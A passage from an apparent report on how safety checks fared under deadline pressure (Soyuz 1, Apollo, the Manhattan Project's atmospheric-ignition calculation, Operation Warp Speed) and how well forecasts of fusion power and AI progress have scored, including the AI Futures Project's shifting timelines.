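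The 2011 book *Starman* told a more elaborate story, in which Yuri Gagarin wrote a memo listing the ship's faults and Komarov flew, knowing he would die, to spare Gagarin, his backup. This account relies heavily on one former KGB officer, Venyamin Russayev, according to a post by the journalist Robert Krulwich that RFE/RL quotes. In OpenMind's *The Hero of Soyuz 1 Between Myth and Reality*, the historian Asif Siddiqi says no reliable evidence shows Gagarin complaining about the defects. He thinks the cosmonauts knew the risk was high but did not expect a death. Most of the engineers talked themselves into believing the ship was ready, and that more useful lesson is lost in a story where everyone knew it was doomed.

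### How Apollo recovered

NASA next flew a crew on 11 October 1968, more than 20 months after the fire. By then its engineers had replaced or rearranged the flammable materials in the cabin, which the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences considered the most important improvement. They had also fitted a hatch that opened in seconds. NASA now classed every test in pure oxygen as hazardous. Grumman also fireproofed the lunar lander it was building, which delayed the work by three or four months.

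NASA also changed who could make decisions about safety. It created a flight safety office independent of the managers who ran the flights, and Congress ordered it to appoint a panel of safety advisers. George Low replaced Shea as manager of the spacecraft programme, and North American replaced the head of its space division. Five days after the fire, Low had restricted tests that used concentrated oxygen under pressure. His order, reproduced by Apollo Explorer, allowed exceptions for urgent schedules, but only the director of the Houston space centre could grant them.

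NASA had room in its budget and schedule for the delay. Its estimate for the whole programme rose by $472 million, or about 2 per cent, to $23.19 billion. The fire happened almost three years before the deadline, and the lander, the Saturn V rocket, the computers and the training simulators were not ready anyway. The delay gave their builders time to catch up, so it pushed back the landing by much less than 20 months. If the fire had happened in January 1969, NASA would have had to choose between the redesign and the deadline.

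A fixed goal helped because nobody had to argue again about what Apollo was for. NASA froze the spacecraft's design during production and kept North American from taking on follow-on projects. The deadline became more flexible, at least officially. The Senate committee wanted to keep it as a management tool but ranked safety above it. Brooke and Percy went further, calling the deadline "more incentive than directive" and saying that a landing in the 1970s would be no disaster.

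The failure was public, so NASA had to explain it to reporters and to Congress. The Soviet government had kept the Soyuz failures secret, which let Kamanin tell Polish radio in March 1967 that haste had killed the Apollo crew and that his own country was in no such hurry. After Komarov's death the Soviet Union waited 18 months before flying another cosmonaut, almost as long as NASA had waited, so secrecy did not prevent a long pause once someone had died. The Soviet Union lost the Moon race largely because its Moon rocket, a separate project, failed on all four test flights.

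NASA kept hurrying after the fire. Its November 1967 schedule included a third uncrewed test of the Saturn V. The second test, in April 1968, suffered engine failures and severe vibration. Engineers tested their repairs on the ground, and NASA skipped the third uncrewed test and put a crew on the next rocket, sending them around the Moon in December as Apollo 8. The lander was late, and American intelligence thought the Soviet Union might fly people around the Moon first. The flight went well, but one success can't show whether NASA's decision was sound or just lucky.

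The safety improvements also faded. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, warned that cold weather might keep the rockets' rubber seals from working. Managers overruled them, and all seven people aboard died. This time the official inquiry did blame pressure to keep up a crowded launch schedule, among other causes. It also found that NASA's safety organisation had lost staff and influence since Apollo.

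### Checking whether a bomb could ignite the air

The Manhattan Project worked in a greater hurry than Apollo, but its physicists still checked the most extreme danger they could think of. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat, and that the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Teller took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who later headed the project's theoretical division.

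They could answer the question by comparing how fast fusing nuclei would heat the air with how fast the hot air would lose energy, mainly as radiation from its electrons. If the loss was faster at every temperature, the reaction would die out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed the worst case, that nuclei would react whenever they came close enough to touch. Even under that assumption, the air would lose energy faster than fusion supplied it.

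The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures. But to heat a dangerous volume of air that far, a bomb would have needed to split more than a million kilograms of nuclear material, while the first bomb split about one kilogram. These figures come from a 1946 version of the calculation, though Teller and a colleague had apparently produced an earlier one in 1943. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists had ruled out the danger by the first test, in July 1945. The 1946 version was slightly more cautious and recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

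This check was unusually easy to keep. A few theorists could do it on paper while everyone else carried on, so it delayed the project very little. The people building the bomb were also in as much danger as anyone else, which gave them a strong reason to take the check seriously. What they would have done if the answer had been uncertain, with thousands of people already at work, is less clear.

The project was much less careful with everyday dangers. In September 1944 an explosion at a pilot uranium enrichment plant in Philadelphia killed two men. In August 1945 Harry Daghlian accidentally dropped a brick onto an assembly around a plutonium core at Los Alamos and received a fatal dose of radiation. In May 1946 Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold a metal shell partly open around the same core. The screwdriver slipped, and he also received a fatal dose. A wartime deadline may have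 contributed to the first accident, but the other two happened after Japan had announced its surrender, so wartime habits may have continued after the urgency had passed.

### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the American government launched Operation Warp Speed, a programme to produce vaccines against Covid-19. The government wanted the first doses by January 2021, though new vaccines usually take years. Companies normally test a vaccine in increasingly large trials and mass-produce it only if it works, because many fail. The government paid them to mass-produce doses during the trials. If a vaccine failed, the government would lose the money and throw the doses away.

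In the inequality for hurrying, *C* is the extra money spent and *r* is the added chance of disaster. Warp Speed gained time mainly by spending more (raising *C*), while the large final trials kept *r* low. Volunteers in each trial received either the vaccine or a dummy injection without knowing which.

| Vaccine | Final US trial began | Volunteers | First US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | July 2020 | about 43,500 | 11 December 2020 |
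| Moderna | July 2020 | about 30,400 | 18 December 2020 |
| AstraZeneca | August 2020 | about 32,000 | never |
| Johnson & Johnson | September 2020 | about 44,000 | 27 February 2021 |
| Novavax | December 2020 | about 30,000 | July 2022 |

Pfizer paid for its own development, but the government agreed in advance to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if the vaccine succeeded.

The trials ended quickly partly because so many people were catching the virus. In Moderna's trial, 185 people given a placebo fell ill with Covid-19, compared with 11 in the vaccine group, which was about the same size. The vaccine therefore prevented about 94 per cent of cases. With fewer infections, the same trial would have taken much longer to produce a clear result.

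President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November. In October the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had to authorise any vaccine, told companies that they must follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose. This made authorisation before the election practically impossible. Pfizer announced its first good result on 9 November and applied on 20 November, once it had the safety data.

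By early December, more than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of Covid-19, so a delay in vaccination meant more deaths, whereas a delay in the Moon landing would have embarrassed the government. Keeping every possible check would therefore not have been the safest choice either. Each extra week of testing made sense only if it was likely to prevent more harm than it caused.

The trials could not find very rare side effects. If 15,000 people receive a vaccine, a side effect that affects one person in 5,000 has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once. The dangerous blood clots linked to the Johnson & Johnson vaccine affected only a few people per million. Regulators discovered them in April 2021, after nearly seven million Americans had received the vaccine. A slower trial of the same size would almost certainly have missed the clots too.

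Rushing did more damage in the vaccine factories. In early 2021, workers at a Baltimore plant contaminated a batch of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine with ingredients from AstraZeneca's, ruining up to 15 million doses. Quality tests caught the mistake, so no one was injured.

Russia hurried in a riskier way, approving a vaccine called Sputnik V, named after the satellite, on 11 August 2020, after testing it on 76 people and before starting its large final trial. The vaccine was later reported to be about 92 per cent effective in that trial. The decision seems to have turned out well medically, but nobody knew whether it would when Russia approved the vaccine.

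### What differed between the cases

The table compares three conditions that might explain why some checks survived.

| Case | Did the people in charge recognise the danger? | Would the check delay the finish? | Could an outside body stop them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo before the fire | No | Probably | No |
| Soyuz 1 | Partly | Yes | No |
| Apollo after the fire | Yes | Yes, but there was time to spare | Only Congress |
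| Atmospheric ignition | Yes | No | No |
| Warp Speed | Yes | Yes | Yes, the FDA |
| Sputnik V | Yes | Yes | No |

Recognising a danger helps, but the Soyuz engineers knew about three failed flights and went ahead anyway. The ignition check survived without outside supervision, probably because it did not slow anyone down. Outside authority seems to matter most when a check would delay the project and leaders badly want to meet the deadline. The FDA could make the companies wait because it was not responsible for delivering vaccines on time. Money helps only when it can buy time without removing the check, as it did for Apollo after the fire and for Warp Speed.

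This explanation is plausible, but six cases can't prove it. Three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways, so the cases can't cover every combination, and two of them come from the same programme. The cases also involve very different technologies, and they are famous because they ended in disaster or success. Outcomes can also mislead. Before the Apollo fire, NASA had flown 16 crewed missions with pure oxygen in the cabin without a fatal fire, so anyone judging by results in 1966 would have considered the practice safe.

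## Why forecasts made inside big programmes missed or hit

The people who run a large technical programme usually know more about it than anyone else, yet their forecasts can be wrong by decades. In 1976 American officials thought a fusion power station could be running by 1998, but nobody had built one by 2023. Other programmes, including the Manhattan Project, came much closer to their forecast dates. Four things commonly go wrong, and there is a way to check for each.

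| What goes wrong | How to check |
|---|---|
| The forecast is also a request for funds | Compare it with the dates the same people give when no money depends on the answer |
| One unsolved part holds up the whole | List the parts and ask whether anyone has made each one work |
| The forecasters assume money that never comes | Compare planned and actual budgets, then see whether the parts that got their money were on time |
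| The people who know most have the most at stake | Ask people who understand the work but don't gain from it |

The need for funds mainly affects what people say. Having a career or reputation at stake can also affect what they believe, so an insider may be sincere and still too optimistic. All four problems appear in the history of fusion.

### The ZETA announcement

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as in the Sun and in a hydrogen bomb. A fusion power station would have to heat a gas of heavy hydrogen to many millions of degrees and hold it together long enough to get back more energy than the heating used. In the 1950s Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union each worked on fusion power in secret.

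In 1957 scientists at Harwell, the British nuclear laboratory, switched on a ring-shaped machine called ZETA. That August it began producing large numbers of neutrons, which heavy hydrogen nuclei can give off when they fuse. If the nuclei were fusing because the whole gas was hot, a bigger machine might one day generate power. But electric fields might instead have been driving a few fast nuclei into slower ones. Physicists had been fusing nuclei that way since the 1930s, and it always used more energy than it produced.

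Sir John Cockcroft, who ran Harwell, told a press conference in January 1958 that nobody had yet proved where ZETA's neutrons came from. *Sixty years ago* (2018), published by the international fusion project ITER, reports that journalists pressed him until he said he was "90 percent certain" that they came from true thermonuclear fusion. *The story of 'Britain's Sputnik'* (Pease, 2008) recounts that most newspapers then promised fusion electricity in 20 years. The Daily Mail called ZETA as great a triumph as the Soviet satellite. The minister R. A. Butler told Parliament that Cockcroft had perhaps erred "on the side of modesty" about the number of years, but also warned that much research remained (Hansard, *Controlled Thermonuclear Reactions*). Less than four months after the press conference, Harwell withdrew the claim because the neutrons had come from instabilities in the gas.

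One miss doesn't show that 90 per cent was an unreasonable figure, since someone who is 90 per cent certain should be wrong one time in ten. But at least one expert outside Harwell had seen the problem. Just as Harwell announced its results, Lyman Spitzer, the founder of the American fusion programme, pointed out in Nature that they did not fit the theory. Spitzer had a stake too, but because he was working on a rival design, he stood to gain if Harwell was wrong. When no disinterested expert is available, rivals may be the best substitute. A decade later, when Soviet physicists reported excellent results from a new machine, the tokamak, a British team went to check the measurements and confirmed them.

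### One plan with five dates

The oil crisis of the 1970s and the success of the tokamak brought fusion much more money. In July 1976 the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which had taken over reactor development from the Atomic Energy Commission, set out five possible schedules in its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*. The costs below are in 1978 dollars and cover the period from 1978 until a demonstration power station starts up.

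| Schedule | Demonstration plant | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Steady research | Might never be built | – |
| Moderate growth | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The faster schedules, except for the maximum effort, cost less in total because the government would pay for fewer years of research. The reasoning was sensible, but it was also a convenient argument for a bigger annual budget, made by the people who would spend the money.

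ERDA worked out the aggressive schedule in most detail. A tokamak power station could run in 1995 if experiments went well, or in 2005 if they were disappointing. Really poor results would lead to a reassessment in 1982, with no date set for a power station. Ten years is a narrow range for a machine that nobody knew how to build. ERDA listed 21 elements that the programme had to master, such as keeping impurities out of the gas and finding materials for the reactor. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of being ready on time, the chance that all 21 would be ready is 0.9 to the power of 21, or about 11 per cent. Real delays aren't independent, and engineers can sometimes work around a late part, so this isn't an estimate of ERDA's chances. But a manager who is told that each of 21 parts will probably be on time can easily conclude that the whole project will be too.

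In *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004), Stephen Dean, who led the planning, compared the plan with what the government spent. Congress endorsed the goal in 1980 with a law calling for $20 billion over 20 years, but the energy crisis was ending and the government never carried the law out. The aggressive schedule required $746 million for 1990, in 1978 dollars. The actual budget that year was $318 million in 1990 dollars, less than a quarter of the required amount after inflation. By 1997 the budget had fallen to $225 million, which bought less than the 1976 budget had. The United States built only the first of the four big tokamaks in the plan.

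Better results would probably not have saved the fusion budget. Conn (1999) argues in *Reflections on Fusion's History* that every major rise and fall in support for fusion followed a large outside event, and that scientific achievements alone never produced a lasting increase.

### When the condition fails

ERDA's date of 1998 depended on funding, which ERDA wrote would be "finally decided by others". The money didn't come, so the forecast was never tested, and it is unfair to call it wrong. The slowest schedule, under which a power station might never be built, came closest to what happened.

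Any programme can blame a delay on its budget, so it helps to look at fusion projects that did get their money. The National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers to crush a pellet of fuel, cost several billion dollars, mostly from the nuclear weapons budget. In 2004 Dean reported that it was aiming to ignite a pellet around 2010. The laser was finished in 2009, but ignition came only in December 2022. ITER, a giant tokamak in France with seven international partners, was meant to start up in 2016. In 2024 its managers proposed starting research in 2034. Both projects had their own difficulties, and lasers are a different technology from the one ERDA preferred. Still, their delays make it likely that a fully funded American programme would also have missed 1998, though nobody can say by how much.

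A conditional forecast also leaves out how likely its condition is to be met, which many people need to know. Someone planning the electricity supply in 1976 wanted a date for fusion that allowed for the chance that Congress would not fund it. The aggressive schedule needed steady support from about ten successive Congresses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each had a 90 per cent chance of keeping up the funding and that the scientists then had an even chance of success. The chance that all ten would keep up the funding was about 35 per cent, so the chance of a power station by 1998 was about 17 per cent. A planner could have published real estimates for both steps.

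Later advisers also made forecasts that depended on funding. In 1990 a government committee recommended 2025 as the date for a demonstration plant and assumed a budget of $620 million by 1996. Congress provided $244 million in 1996. A presidential panel had judged the 2025 goal reasonable in 1995 if the necessary funds were available, the American Institute of Physics reported.

### Programmes that came near their dates

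In July 1941 a British government committee of scientists, known as MAUD, estimated that the material for an atomic bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. That November an American committee under the physicist Arthur Compton expected bombs in significant quantity within three or four years, given an all-out effort. The first test took place in July 1945, three years and eight months after the American estimate. That estimate was good, if a handful of bombs counts as a significant quantity, while the British one was about a year and a half too early. The British did much worse on cost. They expected a uranium separation plant to cost about £5 million, then worth $20 million, but the American plant that used the same method cost about $500 million.

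Lyndon Johnson's date for the Apollo Moon landing, 1966 or 1967, was too early, and so was the 1967 or 1968 that Wernher von Braun thought possible with a crash programme. But Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969, five months before Kennedy's target date, which had allowed enough extra time to absorb the insiders' optimism. NASA's head, James Webb, reportedly allowed a margin for cost too, roughly doubling his staff's estimate before he gave the White House a figure of more than $20 billion. Apollo cost about $25 billion. Officials asking for funds don't always give low estimates, because those who expect to stay in charge may fear having to ask for more.

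The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the three billion chemical letters of human DNA in 15 years for $3 billion. It finished in April 2003, more than two years early, for about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. A race with a company called Celera helped. In 1998 Celera announced that it would finish within three years, and the public project moved its own dates forward. The target was also easier to meet because the project's definition of "finished" left out about 8 per cent of the genome, which the machines of the time couldn't read reliably. Other scientists didn't fill in most of that gap until 2022.

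In each of these programmes, the basic science was largely settled, the goal was easy to recognise, and governments kept paying. Fusion's goal, a power station that produces electricity, was also easy to recognise, but nobody fully understood how the hot gas would behave in a larger machine.

The bomb builders had a serious unsolved problem too. In mid-1944 they found that their simple design, which fired one piece of nuclear material into another, wouldn't work with plutonium. They had to develop a much harder method, implosion, in about a year. They were also producing uranium, which did work in the simple design, so they would still have had a bomb in 1945 if implosion had failed. Pursuing several routes to the same goal can do more to keep a programme on schedule than having no unsolved problems, though it is far more expensive.

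Settled science and a clear goal aren't enough to keep a programme on time. The James Webb Space Telescope had both but launched in December 2021 instead of 2007. It is also easy to find common features in three famous successes after the fact.

### Grading old forecasts in bulk

Some researchers have graded whole lists of forecasts to avoid hand-picking examples. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale, and about 45 per cent were judged to have come true. The experts gave high marks to satellite broadcasts to the home and low marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

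Kahn and Wiener were probably far too confident. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, examined their wording in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016). Kahn and Wiener gave a separate list of "less likely" innovations odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83 per cent, so they must have thought the 100 innovations on their main list were more likely than that.

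Forecasts about military technology did better in a 2018 study by Kott and Perconti, two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* took 81 predictions about 2020 from five works dated 1991 to 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored them from 0 (false) to 1 (true), with at least four scoring each prediction. The average score was 0.76.

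That is much higher than the 14 per cent success rate that an earlier study by Fye and colleagues found for forecasts more than ten years ahead, but the two studies used different tests. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened close to the predicted year. An event expected in 20 years had to happen between 14 and 26 years after the forecast. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even as a tested prototype. They also left out vague forecasts and technologies that nobody had predicted. Some of the forecasts they included contradicted each other. For example, one writer expected aircraft with laser weapons and another expected none, so one of them was bound to do well. Kott and Perconti's study is good evidence that experts can foresee which technologies will arrive, but much weaker evidence that they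 can predict when.

Both studies found that forecasts about information technology did best. In Albright's study, about 80 per cent of forecasts about computers and communication came true, compared with less than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti's average scores were 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for physical ones such as guns and vehicles. Albright suggests that forecasters had a trend to extend, because computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967. Extending trends doesn't guarantee accuracy, however. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who relies heavily on trends, graded his own predictions for 2009 as 86 per cent correct, while the programmer Dan Luu, judging a different selection, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 per cent.

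*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions of when machines would match human thinking. More than a third put it 16 to 25 years ahead, which is soon enough to seem important but far enough off that the forecaster would not soon be proved wrong. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, including some by people who had also expected AI in about 20 years.

The paper's better-known claim, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the comparison had used the wrong spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than whether the predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54 per cent of those by researchers working on human-level AI fell 10 to 25 years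 ahead, compared with 27 per cent of those by other AI researchers. This may mean that having more at stake makes people more optimistic, but optimists are also more likely to choose that work, and each group had few predictions.

Muehlhauser later looked for better evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and found little. He gives several reasons in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). Most old forecasts are vague, such as one from 1964 about "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and they seldom include probabilities. There is usually no simple method, such as extending a trend line, to compare them with, so a high score may mean only that the forecasts were easy. Forecasters also had little reason to be careful, because hardly anyone planned to check their forecasts.

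### Using the record of similar projects

People underestimate how long their own work will take even when they have nobody to impress. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the planning fallacy. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler and colleagues, 37 students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average, or 49 days if everything went as badly as possible, but they took 55. People tend to imagine a task going to plan and forget how often similar tasks ran late.

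Reference-class forecasting is meant to correct this. The forecaster finds a group of similar past projects, looks at how they turned out, and starts from that record before considering what is special about the new one. Kahneman was once on a team writing a school textbook that expected to finish in about two years. One member then recalled that about 40 per cent of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years to finish the book.

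The method works best where there are many similar projects. In 2004 the British government published adjustments based on the costs of past transport schemes. If planners expect a railway to cost £1 billion, they need to budget £1.4 billion for an even chance of staying within budget, and £1.57 billion for an 80 per cent chance.

A new technology has no obvious reference class. In 1976 a forecaster could have compared fusion with ordinary nuclear power, which took 15 years to get from the first chain reaction in 1942 to the first full-scale American power station in 1957. That would have suggested fusion electricity by about 1991. But fusion had not yet had its equivalent of the first chain reaction, so the 15 years had arguably not begun. Fusion's own record was more discouraging, because the 20 years that newspapers had forecast in 1958 were nearly over and no power station was in sight.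 A forecaster who wanted a particular answer could have picked the class to fit. Using several classes makes this harder, and if they give very different dates, the forecast should have a wide range.

It can also help to forecast the parts of a project separately. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which takes a lot of work of a known kind, from insight, which takes a new idea. Forecasters can judge how long a fusion reactor's hall and magnets will take from the many large halls and magnets already built, but they have much less to go on for an idea that nobody has had. Armstrong and Sotala's example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been unsolved since 1859. They thought its age suggested that it would probably not be solved soon. Fourteen years later, in November 2026, it was proved with the help of AI.

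## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). An OpenAI system solved the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026.

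Since 2022, most people who made forecasts about AI have expected too little progress. In the earlier cases of ZETA, the robotaxis and the computer chess champion promised for 1967, people expected too much too soon. The heads of the AI labs also tended to expect too much, but they were often off by months rather than decades.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

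| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens, so anyone whose average is higher than that would have done better by always saying 50 per cent. Raising a forecast from 80 to 95 per cent improves the score by 0.0375 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.2625, seven times as much, if it doesn't. If the true chance is 80 per cent, a forecaster who says 80 per cent will average 0.16, while one who says 95 per cent will average about 0.18. Forecasters therefore do best by stating the probability they believe.

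Sir John Cockcroft was 90 per cent certain about ZETA and turned out to be wrong, which would give him a Brier score of 0.81 on that forecast. A forecaster who is right nine times out of ten when 90 per cent certain will average 0.09, which is excellent because lower scores are better.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, according to an account by Rose Hadshar and the institute. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. The institute later reported that the superforecasters had put the chance at 2.3 per cent and the experts at 8.6 per cent. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached that standard in 2025 with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's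 *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, both very poor on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

The headline of *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) added "They were all wrong". That is a little unfair on this question alone, because events with an 8.6 per cent chance should happen about one time in twelve. But both groups' forecasts were also too low on the tournament's other questions about AI tests, which is stronger evidence that they were wrong.

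### Who expected too little

Todd, a writer who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, reviewed 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, the public, AI experts, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. The experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute also runs. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and on the first two questions below he expected faster progress than most members did.

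| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
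| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he guessed that it would slow halfway back to the earlier trend, but it didn't. He also misread test scores. On a steady trend, a score that doubles from 2 to 4 per cent may later rise from 10 to 20 per cent in the same amount of time, not just from 10 to 12.

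Superforecasters usually rely on reference-class forecasting, which may also have misled them because it can fail when a technology is improving faster than anything in the reference class.

Todd's grading probably exaggerates how one-sided the errors were. He scored forecasts for December 2026 in October, when they could already be proved too low but not yet too high. His own median guess that revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of the year may still prove much too high. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) has the same problem, because it scored its author's January forecasts five months early and found some of them too cautious. But the gap between 32 and 94 per cent on FrontierMath is too large for early scoring to explain.

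The answers to these questions are also linked. If the 2024 trend had faded, AI would probably have scored lower on both mathematics and programming, and the companies might have earned less. Several misses in the same direction are therefore more like one or two mistakes than five.

Some other groups did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. The forecasts were too low for simple computer tasks (60 per cent, against a result of 72.6) and a cybersecurity test (62 per cent, against 82), and too high for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software (88 per cent, against 81). These forecasts looked only about a year ahead, which makes accuracy easier. But in a 2016 survey that looked much further ahead, 352 AI researchers predicted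 when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that their predictions, taken together, had been "just right".

The Brier score can also hide an error in timing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. It happened ten months later. That forecast scores a respectable 0.16, and would have scored the same if the solution had come in 2039. Todd gave a 7 per cent chance of a solution by December 2027, which scores 0.86. Asking forecasters about several deadlines would show when they expected the event.

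The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, both the experts and the superforecasters on the panel expected AI to have more impact than they did nine months earlier.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and others. It describes month by month how AI might automate all coding and then become superintelligent during 2027.

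The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, but newspapers often wrote as if the authors were confident it would happen by then. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50 per cent chance of happening, were later. If someone gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and each later year a smaller one, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median falls several years after it.

The table shows their median dates for when AI will be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every mental task. The dates up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

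| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 for about two years before *AI 2027* came out. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028, mainly because Lifland and a colleague persuaded him that AI could do well on tests and still be far from doing real work. In August he moved it later again and recommended the reasoning in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). By that reasoning, AI would need about four more years to complete month-long tasks 80 per cent of the time if the length of task it could handle kept doubling every 170 days. Lifland had moved his own date later in July, after correcting errors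 in the group's model and seeing evidence that AI tools slowed some programmers down. Wiblin (2026) describes how OpenAI's first reasoning models led many people to expect transformative AI soon, before opinion swung back in the second half of 2025.

Forecasts moved later over the winter mostly because of a new model rather than new evidence. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. Kokotajlo mostly trusted the model over his intuition that progress would be faster, though his intuition now looks more accurate.

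By April 2026 the forecast dates were moving earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives most weight to the length of software tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his bar for full automation from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year.

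Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), estimating that the measures they could check were advancing at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, below the predicted 85, but OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By August the group had raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90 per cent. That is good for such a detailed scenario, though the forecasters did the grading themselves and the estimate depends on which measures they include.

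The scenario's forecasts about the race with China were less accurate than its forecasts about the technology. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and prioritizes getting chips. The AI Futures Project (2026) acknowledges that this doesn't seem to have happened.

The largest change came in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4 per cent. All of them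 now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. The section "The race argument at the frontier AI labs" discusses deliberate slowdowns.

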